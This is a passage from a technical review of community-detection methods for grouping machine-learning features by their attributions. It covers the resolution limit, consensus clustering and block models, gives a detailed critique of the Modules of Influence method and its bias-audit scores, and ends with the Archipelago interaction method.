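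To see why, take $R$ cliques of $b$ nodes. The degrees in one clique add up to $D = b(b-1) + 2$, where the 2 comes from the edges to its neighbours, and the degrees in the whole graph add up to $2m = RD$. Merging two neighbours puts one more edge inside a module, which adds $1/m$ to $Q$. It also raises the expected share of edges inside modules, from $2(D/2m)^2$ to $(2D/2m)^2$, which is an increase of $2/R^2$. The net change is

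$$\Delta Q = \frac{1}{m} - \frac{2}{R^2} = \frac{2}{R}\left(\frac{1}{D} - \frac{1}{R}\right)$$

which is positive whenever $R > D$. With five nodes per clique $D$ is 22, so merging raises $Q$ in any ring of 23 or more cliques. In the ring of 30, each merger adds about 0.0008 and all 15 together add 0.012.

The expected number of edges between two neighbouring cliques is $D^2/2m$, which simplifies to $D/R$. In a ring of 20 this is 1.1, so the single actual edge is fewer than expected and the cliques stay separate. In a ring of 30 it is 0.73, so the same edge favours merging them. The result changes only because the rest of the graph is larger, an effect called the resolution limit. The same rule put the four-feature model into one group because its cross edges were slightly heavier than expected.

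Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that, in general, a module with fewer than about $\sqrt{2m}$ internal edges may be a merger of smaller ones, even if those have almost no edges between them. For the ring of 30, the threshold is about 26 edges, and each merged pair has 21. Modules with more edges between them can merge even when they are much larger.

They also looked for hidden groups in real networks by maximising modularity again inside each module. This raised the number of modules from 9 to 57 in a yeast gene regulation network, and from 4 to 15 in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The second pass ignores the edges between the original modules, so they regard it as a useful check but not a safe procedure. A related algorithm, in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014), splits modules repeatedly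 until it finds no significant structure inside them. On a ring of 24 cliques, it merged several cliques at the first level, separated them correctly at the second, and stopped.

Some weighted graphs avoid the resolution limit. Good and colleagues used the same cliques but spread the weight of each clique's outside edges evenly over all the other cliques. The weight between any two cliques then shrinks as the graph grows, and merging cliques never raises $Q$ if there are more than two. A full co-attribution graph could also avoid the limit if its weak edges stay close to their expected weights. Sparsification removes those edges and makes the graph more like the ring of cliques.

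### Many near-equal divisions

In a ring of 24 five-node cliques, the true division has a $Q$ of 0.8674 and the division into neighbouring pairs has 0.8712. The cliques can be paired in two ways, shifted by one position, which tie for the highest $Q$. The ring can be divided into single cliques and neighbouring pairs in 103,682 ways, all of which score between these two values, inclusive.

Good and colleagues show that this is typical of graphs with clear groups. If a graph has $k$ groups of similar size with few edges between them, merging two of them lowers $Q$ by at most $2/k^2$, or 0.005 for 20 groups. If the groups form a chain, each of the $k-1$ edges that join them can either separate two modules or lie inside one, which gives $2^{k-1}$ divisions as a lower bound on the number of alternatives. More connections between groups allow more combinations, so dense weighted graphs, including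 those that escape the resolution limit, have even more near-equal divisions than sparse ones.

These alternatives can differ even in their largest modules. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring divisions of the 482-node metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, and the composition of the two largest modules accounted for almost half of the disagreement between divisions. They also compared Louvain with simulated annealing, a slower search that sometimes accepts a worse division to explore further. The average density of the modules varied less than half as much across Louvain's results as across simulated annealing's, so repeated Louvain runs can agree even when other good divisions exist.

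Fast algorithms also tend to miss the maximum. *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (2023) compared eight of them with an exact method on 80 graphs, and on average they found a best division for only 19.4% of the graphs. According to *Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms* (2023), divisions that come close to the maximum $Q$ rarely resemble any best division. The first paper recommends exact optimisation, or approximate optimisation with guarantees. This would make results more reproducible, but in the ring of 30 the division with the maximum $Q$ is still wrong.

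### Changing the resolution parameter

With a resolution parameter of $\gamma$, the cliques in the ring stay separate if $\gamma D/R$ is above 1. For 30 cliques of five nodes, any $\gamma$ above 1.36 works until it is high enough to split the cliques themselves. A single value works for the whole ring because all the groups are the same size.

If the 200-node random graph of Guimerà and colleagues is attached to this ring by a single edge, the correct 31 groups are the 30 cliques and the random part, which has no groups of its own. The combined graph has about 730 edges, and the cliques stay separate only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 3. But splitting the random part into the seven groups described earlier raises the score once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.8, so no value of $\gamma$ gives the right answer. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) concludes more generally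 that it seems impossible to avoid both merging small groups and splitting large ones.

The constant Potts model replaces the expected weight with a constant $\gamma$, so each pair of nodes in a module contributes $W_{ij} - \gamma$. Merging two five-node cliques adds 25 pairs but only one edge, so it raises the score only if $\gamma$ is below 0.04, however long the ring is. *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (2011) calls a method resolution-limit-free if it does not find smaller groups when applied to part of the graph, and the constant Potts model meets this definition. But the definition is weak. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) notes that a method that returns every connected piece of a graph as one group also meets it, although that method would put the whole ring in a single group. The analyst still has to choose $\gamma$, which sets how dense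 a group must be.

### Combining repeated runs

Consensus clustering uses the disagreement between runs instead of picking the run with the highest $Q$. *Consensus clustering in complex networks* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2012) tests a version that runs the algorithm many times and records, for every two nodes, the share of runs that put them in the same module. These shares become the edge weights of a new graph. The method then removes the weights below a threshold, runs the algorithm on the new graph, and repeats until all runs agree.

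The ring of 24 cliques shows how this can help. Suppose half of the runs return one pairing and half return the other. Two nodes in the same clique are then grouped together in every run, but nodes in neighbouring cliques are grouped together in only half of them. Any threshold above one half leaves the 24 separate cliques, which is the correct division even though no single run returned it.

Lancichinetti and Fortunato tested the procedure on artificial graphs of 1,000 and 5,000 nodes with known groups, combining 150 runs for each graph. The consensus was closer to the true groups than the average run for all four algorithms they tested, including Louvain.

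Consensus does not protect against groups that arise by chance. Peixoto applied it to a small random graph and found substantial agreement between the best divisions, because every run searched the same accidental pattern of edges. Repeating the algorithm measures only how much the result depends on the algorithm's randomness, so measuring how much it depends on the data requires resampling the inputs and rebuilding the graph, which is how bootstrap stability scores are computed.

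### Stochastic block models

A stochastic block model is a recipe for generating a graph. Each node belongs to a group, and the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. A degree-corrected version also lets nodes in the same group have very different degrees. To find groups, one reverses the recipe and asks which division $c$ best explains the observed graph $G$:

$$P(c \mid G) \propto P(G \mid c)\,P(c)$$

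Peixoto describes this as compression. The most probable division is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the graph, including the description of the groups. A division that fits the edges better is more probable only if it saves more bits in describing the edges than it adds in describing the groups.

A graph of 20 nodes has 190 possible pairs. If 73 of them have edges, listing which ones takes about 183 bits using only the overall density. If the nodes form two groups of ten, with 63 edges inside the groups and 10 between them, using separate densities for pairs inside and between groups shortens the list to 126 bits. Stating each node's group takes 20 bits and stating the extra edge count about 6, so the division saves about 31 bits overall. In a random graph with 73 edges, the best split into halves might leave 26 edges between them, compared with about 38 for a split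 chosen in advance. That split shortens the list by only 10 bits, less than the 26 or so needed to describe the groups, so the shortest description has a single group. By modularity, the split would still be better than a single group, with a $Q$ of about 0.14 rather than 0.

Peixoto distinguishes such inferential methods from descriptive ones, which look for a pattern without modelling how it arose. The choice between them depends on whether a conclusion would lose its value if the graph were random. An engineer who divides a circuit to fit it on a chip needs few connections between the parts, whatever the reason they are few. A researcher who wants to explain how a network is organised needs to know the reason, and Peixoto argues that modularity is unsuitable for this purpose. In one test with 30 planted groups, maximising modularity found 18 while inference found all 30. Across 263 real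 networks, the number of modules correlated strongly with the number found after the edges were randomised.

By this standard, an analyst may use a descriptive method just to shorten a list of features, but anyone who claims that certain features function as a unit in a model should at least check whether a block model finds the same groups. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on economic data because modularity has known flaws.

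The simplest block models also have a resolution limit, which Peixoto removes by modelling how the groups connect as well. Block models can have several equally good divisions, and their results can mislead if the model's assumptions are a poor match for the data.

This last problem is serious for co-attribution graphs. Standard block models treat edges as independent once the groups are known, but similarities constrain one another. If the attributions of features A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do those of B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Fitting a block model can turn this mathematical constraint into a spurious group. Inference therefore solves the problem of chance groups only for graphs that resemble those the model would generate, and we can't assume that attribution graphs do.

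### Why no algorithm is best

In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) prove that all community detection algorithms have the same average accuracy over all possible problems, where a problem is any graph paired with any division of its nodes as the correct answer. They also prove that a graph alone does not determine its true groups, because different processes with different groups can produce the same edges.

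Peixoto objects to reading the first theorem as permission to use any method. Nearly all of the possible problems pair a graph with an unrelated division, and on those no algorithm can do better than guessing. When the groups are related to the edges, some methods perform better than others. Peel and colleagues agree that an algorithm can be superior on a restricted class of graphs. An analyst therefore needs evidence from graphs similar to the one at hand. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) found that most methods return too many or too few groups to some degree. Modularity tended to return too many, while spectral clustering returned too many on some graphs and too few on others.

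Modules can be checked against known labels, such as the topics a researcher has assigned to features, but Peel and colleagues warn that a mismatch has several possible explanations. The labels may be irrelevant to the edges, they may describe a different aspect of the graph, the graph may have no groups, or the algorithm may have failed. Their example is a karate club of 34 members that split into two factions, which researchers often treat as the true groups. A plain block model instead separates leaders from followers, which is also a reasonable description of the club. The degree-corrected version comes closer to the factions.

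Labels are still useful as evidence. Peel and colleagues measure how well a set of labels describes the edges, then shuffle the labels among the nodes many times to see how often the shuffled labels do as well. In networks of friendship, advice and shared work among lawyers at one firm, several attributes passed this test, so none of them can be treated as the one true grouping.

### Null models for attribution graphs

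Rewiring is a poor null model for a co-attribution graph because it destroys the constraint on similarities described above, so even a graph built from noise can have more tightly connected triangles than its rewired versions. Randomising the data used to compute the edges, and then repeating every later step, gives a better null model.

Shuffling each column of the attribution table, as suggested for the four-feature model, takes less compute. Moradi includes an optional test of this kind for single edges. It shuffles one feature's attributions across inputs, calculates how often chance produces as strong an edge, and removes the edges that are not significant after a correction for the number of pairs. Testing modules requires rebuilding and dividing the whole graph after each shuffle. Shuffling has two drawbacks. The attributions in a row no longer add up to a possible output of the model,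 and modules that merely reflect correlated inputs still pass, as $\{x_1, x_2\}$ did.

Retraining on shuffled labels (the target values the model learned to predict) addresses the second drawback. One shuffles the labels among the training examples, trains the same type of model with the same settings, and computes new attributions and a new graph. The inputs keep their correlations but no longer have any real relation to the target. An edge that is just as strong in the retrained models need not reflect anything the original model learned.

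We can try this on the four-feature model. A linear model fitted to shuffled labels would have small, random weights, but the cosine does not depend on their size. Marginal SHAP gives the following edges.

| Pair | Original model | Linear model, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$–$x_2$ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| $x_3$–$x_4$ | 1 | 0.64 |
| Each cross pair | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Only the edge between $x_3$ and $x_4$ is stronger than in the null model, so this comparison removes the false edge that column shuffling would keep. In practice, a flexible model, such as an ensemble of trees, will fit some of the noise and produce accidental interactions, so the researcher has to retrain many times to see how much the edges vary. A heavily regularised model may learn to predict a constant, which leaves no attributions to compare. For a large language model, repeated retraining takes too much compute, so shuffling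 the attributions is more practical.

With either null model, the analyst should repeat any tuning of the threshold and the resolution parameter on every randomised dataset, since the tuning is part of the search. The analyst should also test each module as well as the overall $Q$, because one real module can make the whole division look significant. A suitable comparison is the strongest module of similar size that the same algorithm finds in the randomised graphs. A random set of features would be too weak a comparison, because the algorithm chose the module for its strong internal edges.

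## Modules of Influence: grouping the inputs of tabular models

Moradi published Modules of Influence in October 2025 as a method for tabular models, whose inputs are a fixed set of columns such as age, income and occupation. It follows the four steps of scoring, building edges, sparsifying and dividing, then adds scores that describe each module. In this section, a feature is always one column of the input data.

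### From the attribution table to the modules

The method starts from a table of attributions, which Moradi computes with SHAP, or with integrated gradients for neural networks. The analyst can keep the signs of the attributions, but the method drops them by default.

The method then divides each column by a measure of its typical size, by default the median absolute deviation. This has no effect with the default edge rule, because cosine similarity already divides out each column's size, as does correlation. Scaling matters only for rules that apply one threshold to all columns, or when the analyst also rescales the rows.

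Besides the magnitude cosine, which is the default, and the signed correlation, Moradi offers two other edge rules.

- Mutual information measures any kind of dependence between the two columns, including curved relationships that a correlation misses. It is zero only if the columns are independent.
- Joint exceedance is the share of inputs on which both attributions are large, for example in the top 10% of their own columns.

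We can compare these rules on the four-feature model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3x_4$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8 and only $x_3$ and $x_4$ interact.

| Edge rule | $x_1$–$x_2$ | $x_3$–$x_4$ | Each cross pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude cosine | 0.85 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Signed correlation | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.51 | unlimited | 0 |
| Joint exceedance, top 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

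All four rules give $x_1$ and $x_2$ the second-strongest edge, so changing the rule does not separate correlation from interaction. Mutual information also has no upper limit for identical columns, so its estimate for $x_3$ and $x_4$ would depend on the sample size and on how finely the analyst bins the data. Moradi reports that mutual information needs stronger shrinkage to keep the graph from fragmenting.

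Shrinkage pulls every edge towards the average edge weight $\bar w$:

$$\tilde W_{ij} = \alpha W_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar w$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and an average of 0.5, an edge of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and an edge of 0.3 becomes 0.34. Shrinkage makes the weights more even but keeps their order, so each feature's nearest neighbours stay the same.

An optional permutation test then removes edges that chance could explain. The mutual-$k$ rule keeps a remaining edge only if each feature is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. Moradi recommends a $k$ between 10 and 30. With 128 features and $k = 20$, at most 1,280 of the 8,128 possible edges remain. The rule limits hubs, since even a feature that resembles every other feature can keep only 20 edges. But $k = 20$ is high if the real groups are small. A feature in a group of five has only four partners and could also keep 16 edges to features outside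 the group.

*Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reviews the same choices for networks built from correlations. It describes thresholding as probably the most widespread method and one with multiple problems, and adds that most of its points also apply to mutual information. The mutual-$k$ rule avoids a single global threshold but doesn't correct for the uneven baselines of the magnitude cosine. In a linear model, ten independent binary inputs that are evenly split between 0 and 1 would all have a cosine of 1 with one another, and the rule would keep all 45 edges between them. The permutation test would remove these edges because shuffled columns also have a cosine of 1, so treating the test as optional is risky.

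To keep the graph connected, the method adds back a few nearest-neighbour edges. This can give a feature an edge even if it has no significant relation to any other. The last adjustment divides each edge by a power of its two node totals:

$$W_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{W_{ij}}{(k_i k_j)^{\beta}}$$

where $k_i$ is the total edge weight at feature $i$ and $\beta$ is one half by default. An edge of 0.8 between two features with totals of 16 becomes 0.05, while the same edge between two features with totals of 4 becomes 0.2. Moradi found that this reduces the dominance of hubs and makes the groups more stable.

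The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph. Moradi repeats the process for several values of $k$ and the resolution parameter and selects the most stable division among those that reach a minimum modularity or a sufficiently short description.

### Negative edges

A signed correlation between attributions can be negative, for example when two inputs are positively correlated and the model gives them opposite weights. The default settings hide such cases. In the model $3x_1 - 3x_2$, with a correlation of 0.8 between the inputs, the magnitude cosine is 0.85 and both features join one module. Each attribution has a standard deviation of 3, but they partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 1.9. Moradi therefore advises reporting both the signed and magnitude versions of a module's score.

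An analyst who keeps negative edges can't use ordinary modularity. *Analysis of community structure in networks of correlated data* (Gómez, Jensen and Arenas, 2008) shows this with two groups whose members correlate at +1 within a group and −1 across groups. Suppose one group has three features and the other has two, and each feature also correlates with itself at +1. Each feature's weights sum to 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, and the total over all features is 1. The expected weight then equals the actual weight for every pair, so every division has a modularity of zero, including the correct one.

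Their solution is to calculate modularity separately for positive and negative edges and subtract:

$$Q = \frac{w^+}{w^+ + w^-}\,Q^+ - \frac{w^-}{w^+ + w^-}\,Q^-$$

Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the total sizes of the positive and negative weights. A division now scores well if it puts positive edges inside modules and negative edges between them. In the five-feature example, the correct division has a $Q$ of 0.46. Gómez and colleagues also tested the formula on 97 types of shop in Lyon, with positive edges between types that tend to be near each other and negative edges between types that tend not to be. The formula's groups agreed better with the local chamber of commerce's classification than those from ordinary modularity, although the agreement was modest for both.

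Moradi's software has options to keep edge signs and to place positive and negative edges in separate layers. The paper warns that strongly opposed features can produce ambiguous modules unless the analyst treats negative edges explicitly.

Some negative edges result from the way attributions add up. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if $m$ attributions have equal variance and always add up to the same total, the average correlation between two of them is $-1/(m-1)$, which is −1 for two features and −0.25 for five. In a full attribution table, the total varies from row to row with the model's output, so this effect need not appear. But if an auditor selects only loan applicants with nearly the same score, such as those close to the cut-off, the attributions of different features must offset one another, and the selection creates negative edges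 in the graph. Masuda and colleagues describe a similar effect in metabolism, where conservation of mass forces some pairs of molecules to correlate negatively.

Even without negative edges, the usual formula for expected weight suits similarity data poorly. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) redefines modularity for this reason and notes that the groups depend heavily on the null model. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tested several null models. Two indicated significant groups even in randomised matrices, while another indicated no significant groups in any of five real matrices. Moradi uses the standard formula, so a high modularity is weak evidence that the modules are real.

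### Scores for stability, redundancy, synergy and bias

Once the modules are known, the method gives each one a score on each input by adding up the attributions of its members:

$$\psi^{(s)}(M) = \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i^{(s)}$$

where $M$ is the module and $s$ is the input. Moradi then defines measures of stability, redundancy, synergy and bias exposure. The four-feature model is a useful check on two of them, because we know which features interact.

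The module stability index measures whether the same groups reappear when the data change slightly. The method resamples the rows, 200 times by default, and repeats the later steps each time. It can also vary the background data used by SHAP or add noise to the attributions. It then matches the modules from different runs as closely as possible and averages their overlap:

$$\mathrm{MSI} = \text{average of } \frac{|M \cap M'|}{|M \cup M'|} \text{ over matched modules } M \text{ and } M'$$

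If one run groups age, income and hours worked while another groups income, hours worked and rent, the groups share two of four features, so their overlap is 0.5. An algorithm that always returned a single module would score a perfect 1, so Moradi also requires a minimum modularity.

The *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018) describes an earlier genomics tool that groups short stretches of DNA by their importance scores. Single Louvain runs were somewhat unstable, so the tool uses consensus clustering over 200 runs on the same graph. Moradi's test is stricter because it also varies the data.

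But with many rows, resampling changes little. For 10,000 rows of roughly normal data, the standard error of a correlation is at most about 0.01, so even a module that only reflects correlated inputs will look stable. Resampling also keeps the trained model fixed. Caraker and colleagues retrained models 20 times on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in the importance ranking in more than 10% of the models. Retraining can change how importance is divided between near-duplicate features, and a stability index from one model would not detect this. Moradi does train each model with three seeds.

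The redundancy index is the average absolute correlation between the attributions of a module's members:

$$\mathrm{RI}(M) = \frac{1}{|M|(|M|-1)} \sum_{i \neq j \in M} |\mathrm{corr}(\phi_i, \phi_j)|$$

Moradi interprets high redundancy as a sign that the features are interchangeable and can be pruned with little loss. The four-feature model is a counterexample. The attributions of $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both $\frac{1}{2}x_3x_4$, so their redundancy is 1, the highest possible. Yet neither can replace the other, since the product depends on both. The correlated pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, which does overlap, has a lower redundancy of 0.8.

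Synergy compares the damage from removing two modules together with the damage from removing each separately. If $\Delta(M)$ is the drop in the model's performance when module $M$ is ablated, then

$$\mathrm{Syn}(A,B) = \Delta(A \cup B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

Moradi treats positive synergy as evidence of interaction. To test this, suppose the four-feature model predicts its target perfectly, and measure performance by $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the model explains. Replacing $x_3$ by its average of 0 removes the whole product and lowers $R^2$ by 0.22. Replacing $x_4$, or both features, has the same effect, so their synergy is −0.22. Replacing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone also lowers $R^2$ by 0.22, but replacing both lowers it by 0.78, so their synergy is +0.35.

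Synergy has the wrong sign for both pairs. In an additive model whose predictions match the target, synergy is twice the covariance between the two modules' contributions, divided by the variance of the target. Moradi recommends drawing the replaced values from their distribution given the remaining features, to avoid unrealistic inputs, but this doesn't change the signs in this example. The paper describes a positive synergy between an education module and an income module as consistent with nonlinear interaction. Education and income are usually correlated, so an additive model could produce the same result.

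The bias exposure index compares a module's scores between two groups of people, such as men and women:

$$\mathrm{BEI}(M) = \frac{\left|\bar\psi_a(M) - \bar\psi_{b}(M)\right|}{s(M) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\bar\psi_a$ and $\bar\psi_b$ are the average scores in the two groups, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation within them, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means that the averages are one standard deviation apart.

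### Recovery of planted groups

Moradi tested the method on synthetic data with planted groups and compared it with three alternatives. The main measure was the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts the pairs of features that two divisions both group together and corrects for the number expected by chance. It is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for random ones. In the four-feature model, only $\{x_3,x_4\}$ is a true group, but returning $\{x_1,x_2\}$ as a second group still gives an ARI of 0.57, so a moderately high value does not rule out this kind of error.

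| Method | ARI | Modularity $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Modules of Influence (magnitude cosine) | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.03 |
| SHAP interaction graph | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.41 ± 0.04 |
| Correlations of the raw inputs | 0.52 ± 0.10 | 0.36 ± 0.05 |
| Principal or independent components | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.06 |

The lead over raw correlations is well outside the 95% intervals, so the attributions contained information about the planted groups that the inputs alone did not. That information was presumably about which inputs the model uses.

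The lead over SHAP interaction graphs is less certain, because the two intervals overlap. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference of 0.09 has an interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.19. Moradi proposes a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, paired across random seeds. With three seeds, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, so no difference on a single synthetic dataset could be significant, however large.

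The type of planted group also affects which method scores higher. Some of Moradi's planted groups are blocks of correlated inputs. If the model merely adds the features in such a block, co-attribution can still recover the block, but an interaction graph based on marginal SHAP would correctly have no edges between those features and would score lower as a result. A fairer comparison would report separate results for correlated blocks and for groups that the model combines through products or other interactions.

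The modularity column doesn't compare the methods fairly, because each method's $Q$ appears to come from its own graph. But component methods don't produce a graph, so their $Q$ must come from another method's graph.

Moradi also does not report whether the method finds modules in models trained on shuffled labels. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) ran such a control in related work that grouped trained models by their attributions instead of grouping features. The procedure still found two clusters on average with shuffled labels, so finding more than one cluster was not evidence of anything.

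### Compression and the module table

For the compression test, Moradi replaced 128 columns of attributions with the scores of 18 modules and trained a second model on those scores. The AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, barely changed, from 0.912 to 0.909. The second model's parameter count fell from 45,200 to 9,030.

This result doesn't support the choice of modules. SHAP attributions add up to the original model's output minus its average, so the module scores do too. Adding the 18 scores therefore recovers the original model's ranking of cases exactly, and hence its AUROC. The same would be true of 18 random groups, or of a single group containing all 128 features. Computing the scores also requires running the original model and SHAP on all 128 inputs. A better test of redundancy would be to train a new model on only one or two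 raw inputs from each module and compare it with models trained on randomly chosen inputs.

A separate table describes individual modules. It lists 12 modules with 104 features in total, while the compression test has 18 modules and 128 features, and it reports performance as $R^2$, a regression metric, rather than AUROC. The two tables therefore probably come from different datasets. The columns below show the three most connected modules and the largest one.

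| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 | M11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 6 | 9 | 5 | 43 |
| Edge weight per feature | 10.711 | 7.183 | 10.806 | 0.184 |
| Redundancy | 0.372 | 0.298 | 0.341 | 0.061 |
| Bias exposure | 1.021 | 0.284 | 2.127 | 0.012 |
| Average size of score | 1.247 | 0.603 | 0.109 | 0.008 |
| Drop in $R^2$ when ablated | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.000 |

M11 contains 41% of the features, yet removing it has no measurable effect. It looks like a collection of inputs that the model hardly uses. Identifying these inputs may be useful, but they do not jointly influence the predictions.

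M1 and M3 don't look like separate units either. A feature in M3 has only four possible neighbours inside the module. If the table uses the default edges, whose weights are cosines and can't exceed 1, edges to those neighbours can supply at most 4 of the average total edge weight of 10.8 per feature. At least 63% of the weight must then go to features outside the module. For M1, the share is at least 53%.

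The ablation results also suggest that modules overlap. M1's scores are about 11 times as large as M3's, so in an additive model with independent modules, removing M1 should lower $R^2$ roughly 130 times as much as removing M3. Instead, it lowers $R^2$ less. This could happen if other modules contain most of the same information and the ablation fills in M1's values from them. The drops in $R^2$ from removing each of the 12 modules separately add up to only 0.059.

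On real data, Moradi reports that income, hours worked and employment type form one module, and education and occupation another. The setup mentions income, credit, recidivism and healthcare data, but the results don't name the datasets, so nobody can repeat the analysis from the paper. We would also expect groups like these from the correlations between the inputs.

The paper promises a reference implementation, and its appendix describes a Python package with commands for each step. As of December 2026, the package does not appear to be public, and no one else appears to have replicated or applied the method. The reference list still contains editing notes such as "check authors", which suggests the paper is an early draft.

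In *Personalized colorectal cancer risk assessment through explainable AI and Gut microbiome profiling*, Novielli, Baldi and colleagues (2025) used gut bacteria and clinical data from 453 patients to train a model to distinguish colorectal cancer from adenomas, benign growths that can become cancerous. They then built a related graph from average SHAP interaction values above a percentile threshold. They looked for hubs, the bacteria with many or important connections, but did not divide the graph into modules.

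### Use in bias audits

Moradi proposes ranking modules by bias exposure, inspecting the features in the top few, and weakening those modules to see whether differences between groups shrink. Moradi reports that the differences were concentrated in a few modules, often three or fewer, and that weakening these modules reduced the differences with little loss of accuracy. The text describes the reductions as measurable but gives no numbers.

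The ranking can mislead because bias exposure doesn't account for how much a module matters. Multiplying all of a module's attributions by ten leaves its bias exposure essentially unchanged. In Moradi's table, M3 ranks first, with 2.127, and M1 second, with 1.021. If the two groups of people are equally large and the module scores follow bell curves centred on zero overall, M3 separates the groups' average outputs by about 0.19 and M1 by about 1.4. An auditor who wants to reduce the difference in outputs should therefore start with M1. M1 and M3 also have the largest ablation effects of the 12 modules, so weakening them is likely to reduce accuracy more than weakening any others.

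A module-level audit does have one advantage over ranking single features, because those rankings can be unstable. Caraker and colleagues prove that if a proxy for a protected attribute is strongly correlated with another feature of similar importance, an audit of one trained model has about a 50% chance of flagging the proxy. Retraining with a different seed can reverse the conclusion. In their simulation of 6,602 rejected loan applicants, 43.2% received a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used. The problem requires similar importance as well as correlation. They found no unstable pairs in data from the lender Lending Club, where the correlated features differed clearly in importance.

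Adding up the attributions of such a pair removes much of this instability. In a linear regression on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference between the two estimated weights is 19 times the variance of their sum. The pair's combined effect can therefore be estimated much more precisely than how that effect is split between the two inputs. Caraker and colleagues similarly recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models and reporting inseparable features as tied.

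However, the sum does not show whether the model relies on the proxy. If a module contains postcode and income, its score can be stable even when one trained version of the model uses mostly postcode and another uses mostly income. To tell a proxy from a legitimate reason, an auditor still has to examine the two features separately across several trained versions.

There are also other ways to score a group than adding up ordinary SHAP values. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends the Owen value, which divides credit first between groups and then within each group, when several signals belong to the same source of evidence. One can compute it by revealing features in random order, as with SHAP, but always revealing the members of a group consecutively.

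Suppose a fraud detector raises an alarm if a payment is unusually large and at least one of two location signals is suspicious, and a payment meets all three conditions. SHAP gives the payment size two thirds of the credit and each location signal one sixth, so Moradi's sum for the location module is one third. The Owen value gives the location module one half, because the alarm requires both kinds of evidence equally, and each signal gets one quarter. The groups must be known before the Owen value is computed, so an analyst could find the modules first and then recompute the credit.

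Moradi describes the method as a way to generate hypotheses, not a substitute for causal analysis or expert judgement. An unobserved factor can make two features' attributions rise and fall together, and modules found in one population may not exist in another. Moradi recommends checking the modules with different attribution methods and background data, and having people review any change before deployment. Moradi also warns that removing a protected attribute from a model while keeping a module full of its proxies can make the harm worse and harder to see.

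## Grouping the inputs behind a single prediction

Moradi's modules describe a whole dataset, because co-attribution compares two features' attributions across many inputs. An applicant who wants to know why a model rejected their loan application needs a graph of a single prediction. Each feature then has only one attribution, so attributions can't be correlated. The edges have to be interaction values instead, which an analyst can estimate by changing parts of the input and rerunning the model. The features are the parts of the input, such as table columns, words, sentences or brain regions.

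The groups behind one prediction can differ from the groups found across a dataset. In film reviews, "not" may interact with "good" in one review and with "bad" in another, so each review contains one pair. A graph averaged over all the reviews links "good" to "bad" through "not", even if "good" and "bad" never interact.

### Archipelago and the chaining problem

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, introduced Archipelago, which divides an input into "islands" of interacting features. It compares the input $x^*$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a sentence of blanks. For each pair of features it computes the bracket from the interaction value, with absent features set to their baseline values. This bracket, $B_{ij}$, depends on which other features are present. In a sentence of 20 words, every pair has $2^{18}$ such contexts, or about 262,000. Archipelago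 uses only two of them, the one in which all other words are present and the one in which all are blank:

$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(B_{ij}(x^*)^2 + B_{ij}(x')^2\right)$$

This takes 422 model runs for 20 words. The shortcut assumes that mixing real words with blanks does not itself create interactions.

Archipelago then merges all pairs that share a feature, so its groups are the connected components of the graph. If several features interact jointly, every pair among them also interacts, so merging the pairs recovers the whole set. A group's attribution is the change in output when its real values replace the blanks in the baseline.

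But merging can also group features that have little to do with each other. In the model $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4$, it puts $x_1$ and $x_4$ in one group although no term contains both. A single weak edge is enough to join two groups. If two triangles of features have one edge between them, merging returns one group of six. Maximizing modularity would keep the triangles apart, because that split has a $Q$ of 0.36 and the single group has a $Q$ of 0.

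One of the synthetic functions that Tsang and colleagues used has this problem. It has 40 inputs, with one term that depends jointly on features 1 to 20 and another that depends jointly on features 11 to 30. Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above all the others, but merging all the interacting pairs would give a group of 30 features in which 100 of the 435 pairs do not interact. The experiment scored only the ranking of pairs. Archipelago's ranking was perfect on all four test functions, while no other method scored above 0.78 on three of them (0.5 is chance). Those three functions contain all-or-nothing conditions that suit Archipelago's two contexts.

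To keep the groups small, the method can limit the number of pairs before merging. Tsang and colleagues kept the top three pairs for sentences and the top five for chest X-rays, and built a slider to vary the number. In one review, "predictable" and "but" have negative attributions at first. With more pairs included, they join the phrase "jumps with style" and their attributions become positive, so the sign of a word's attribution can depend on how many pairs are kept.

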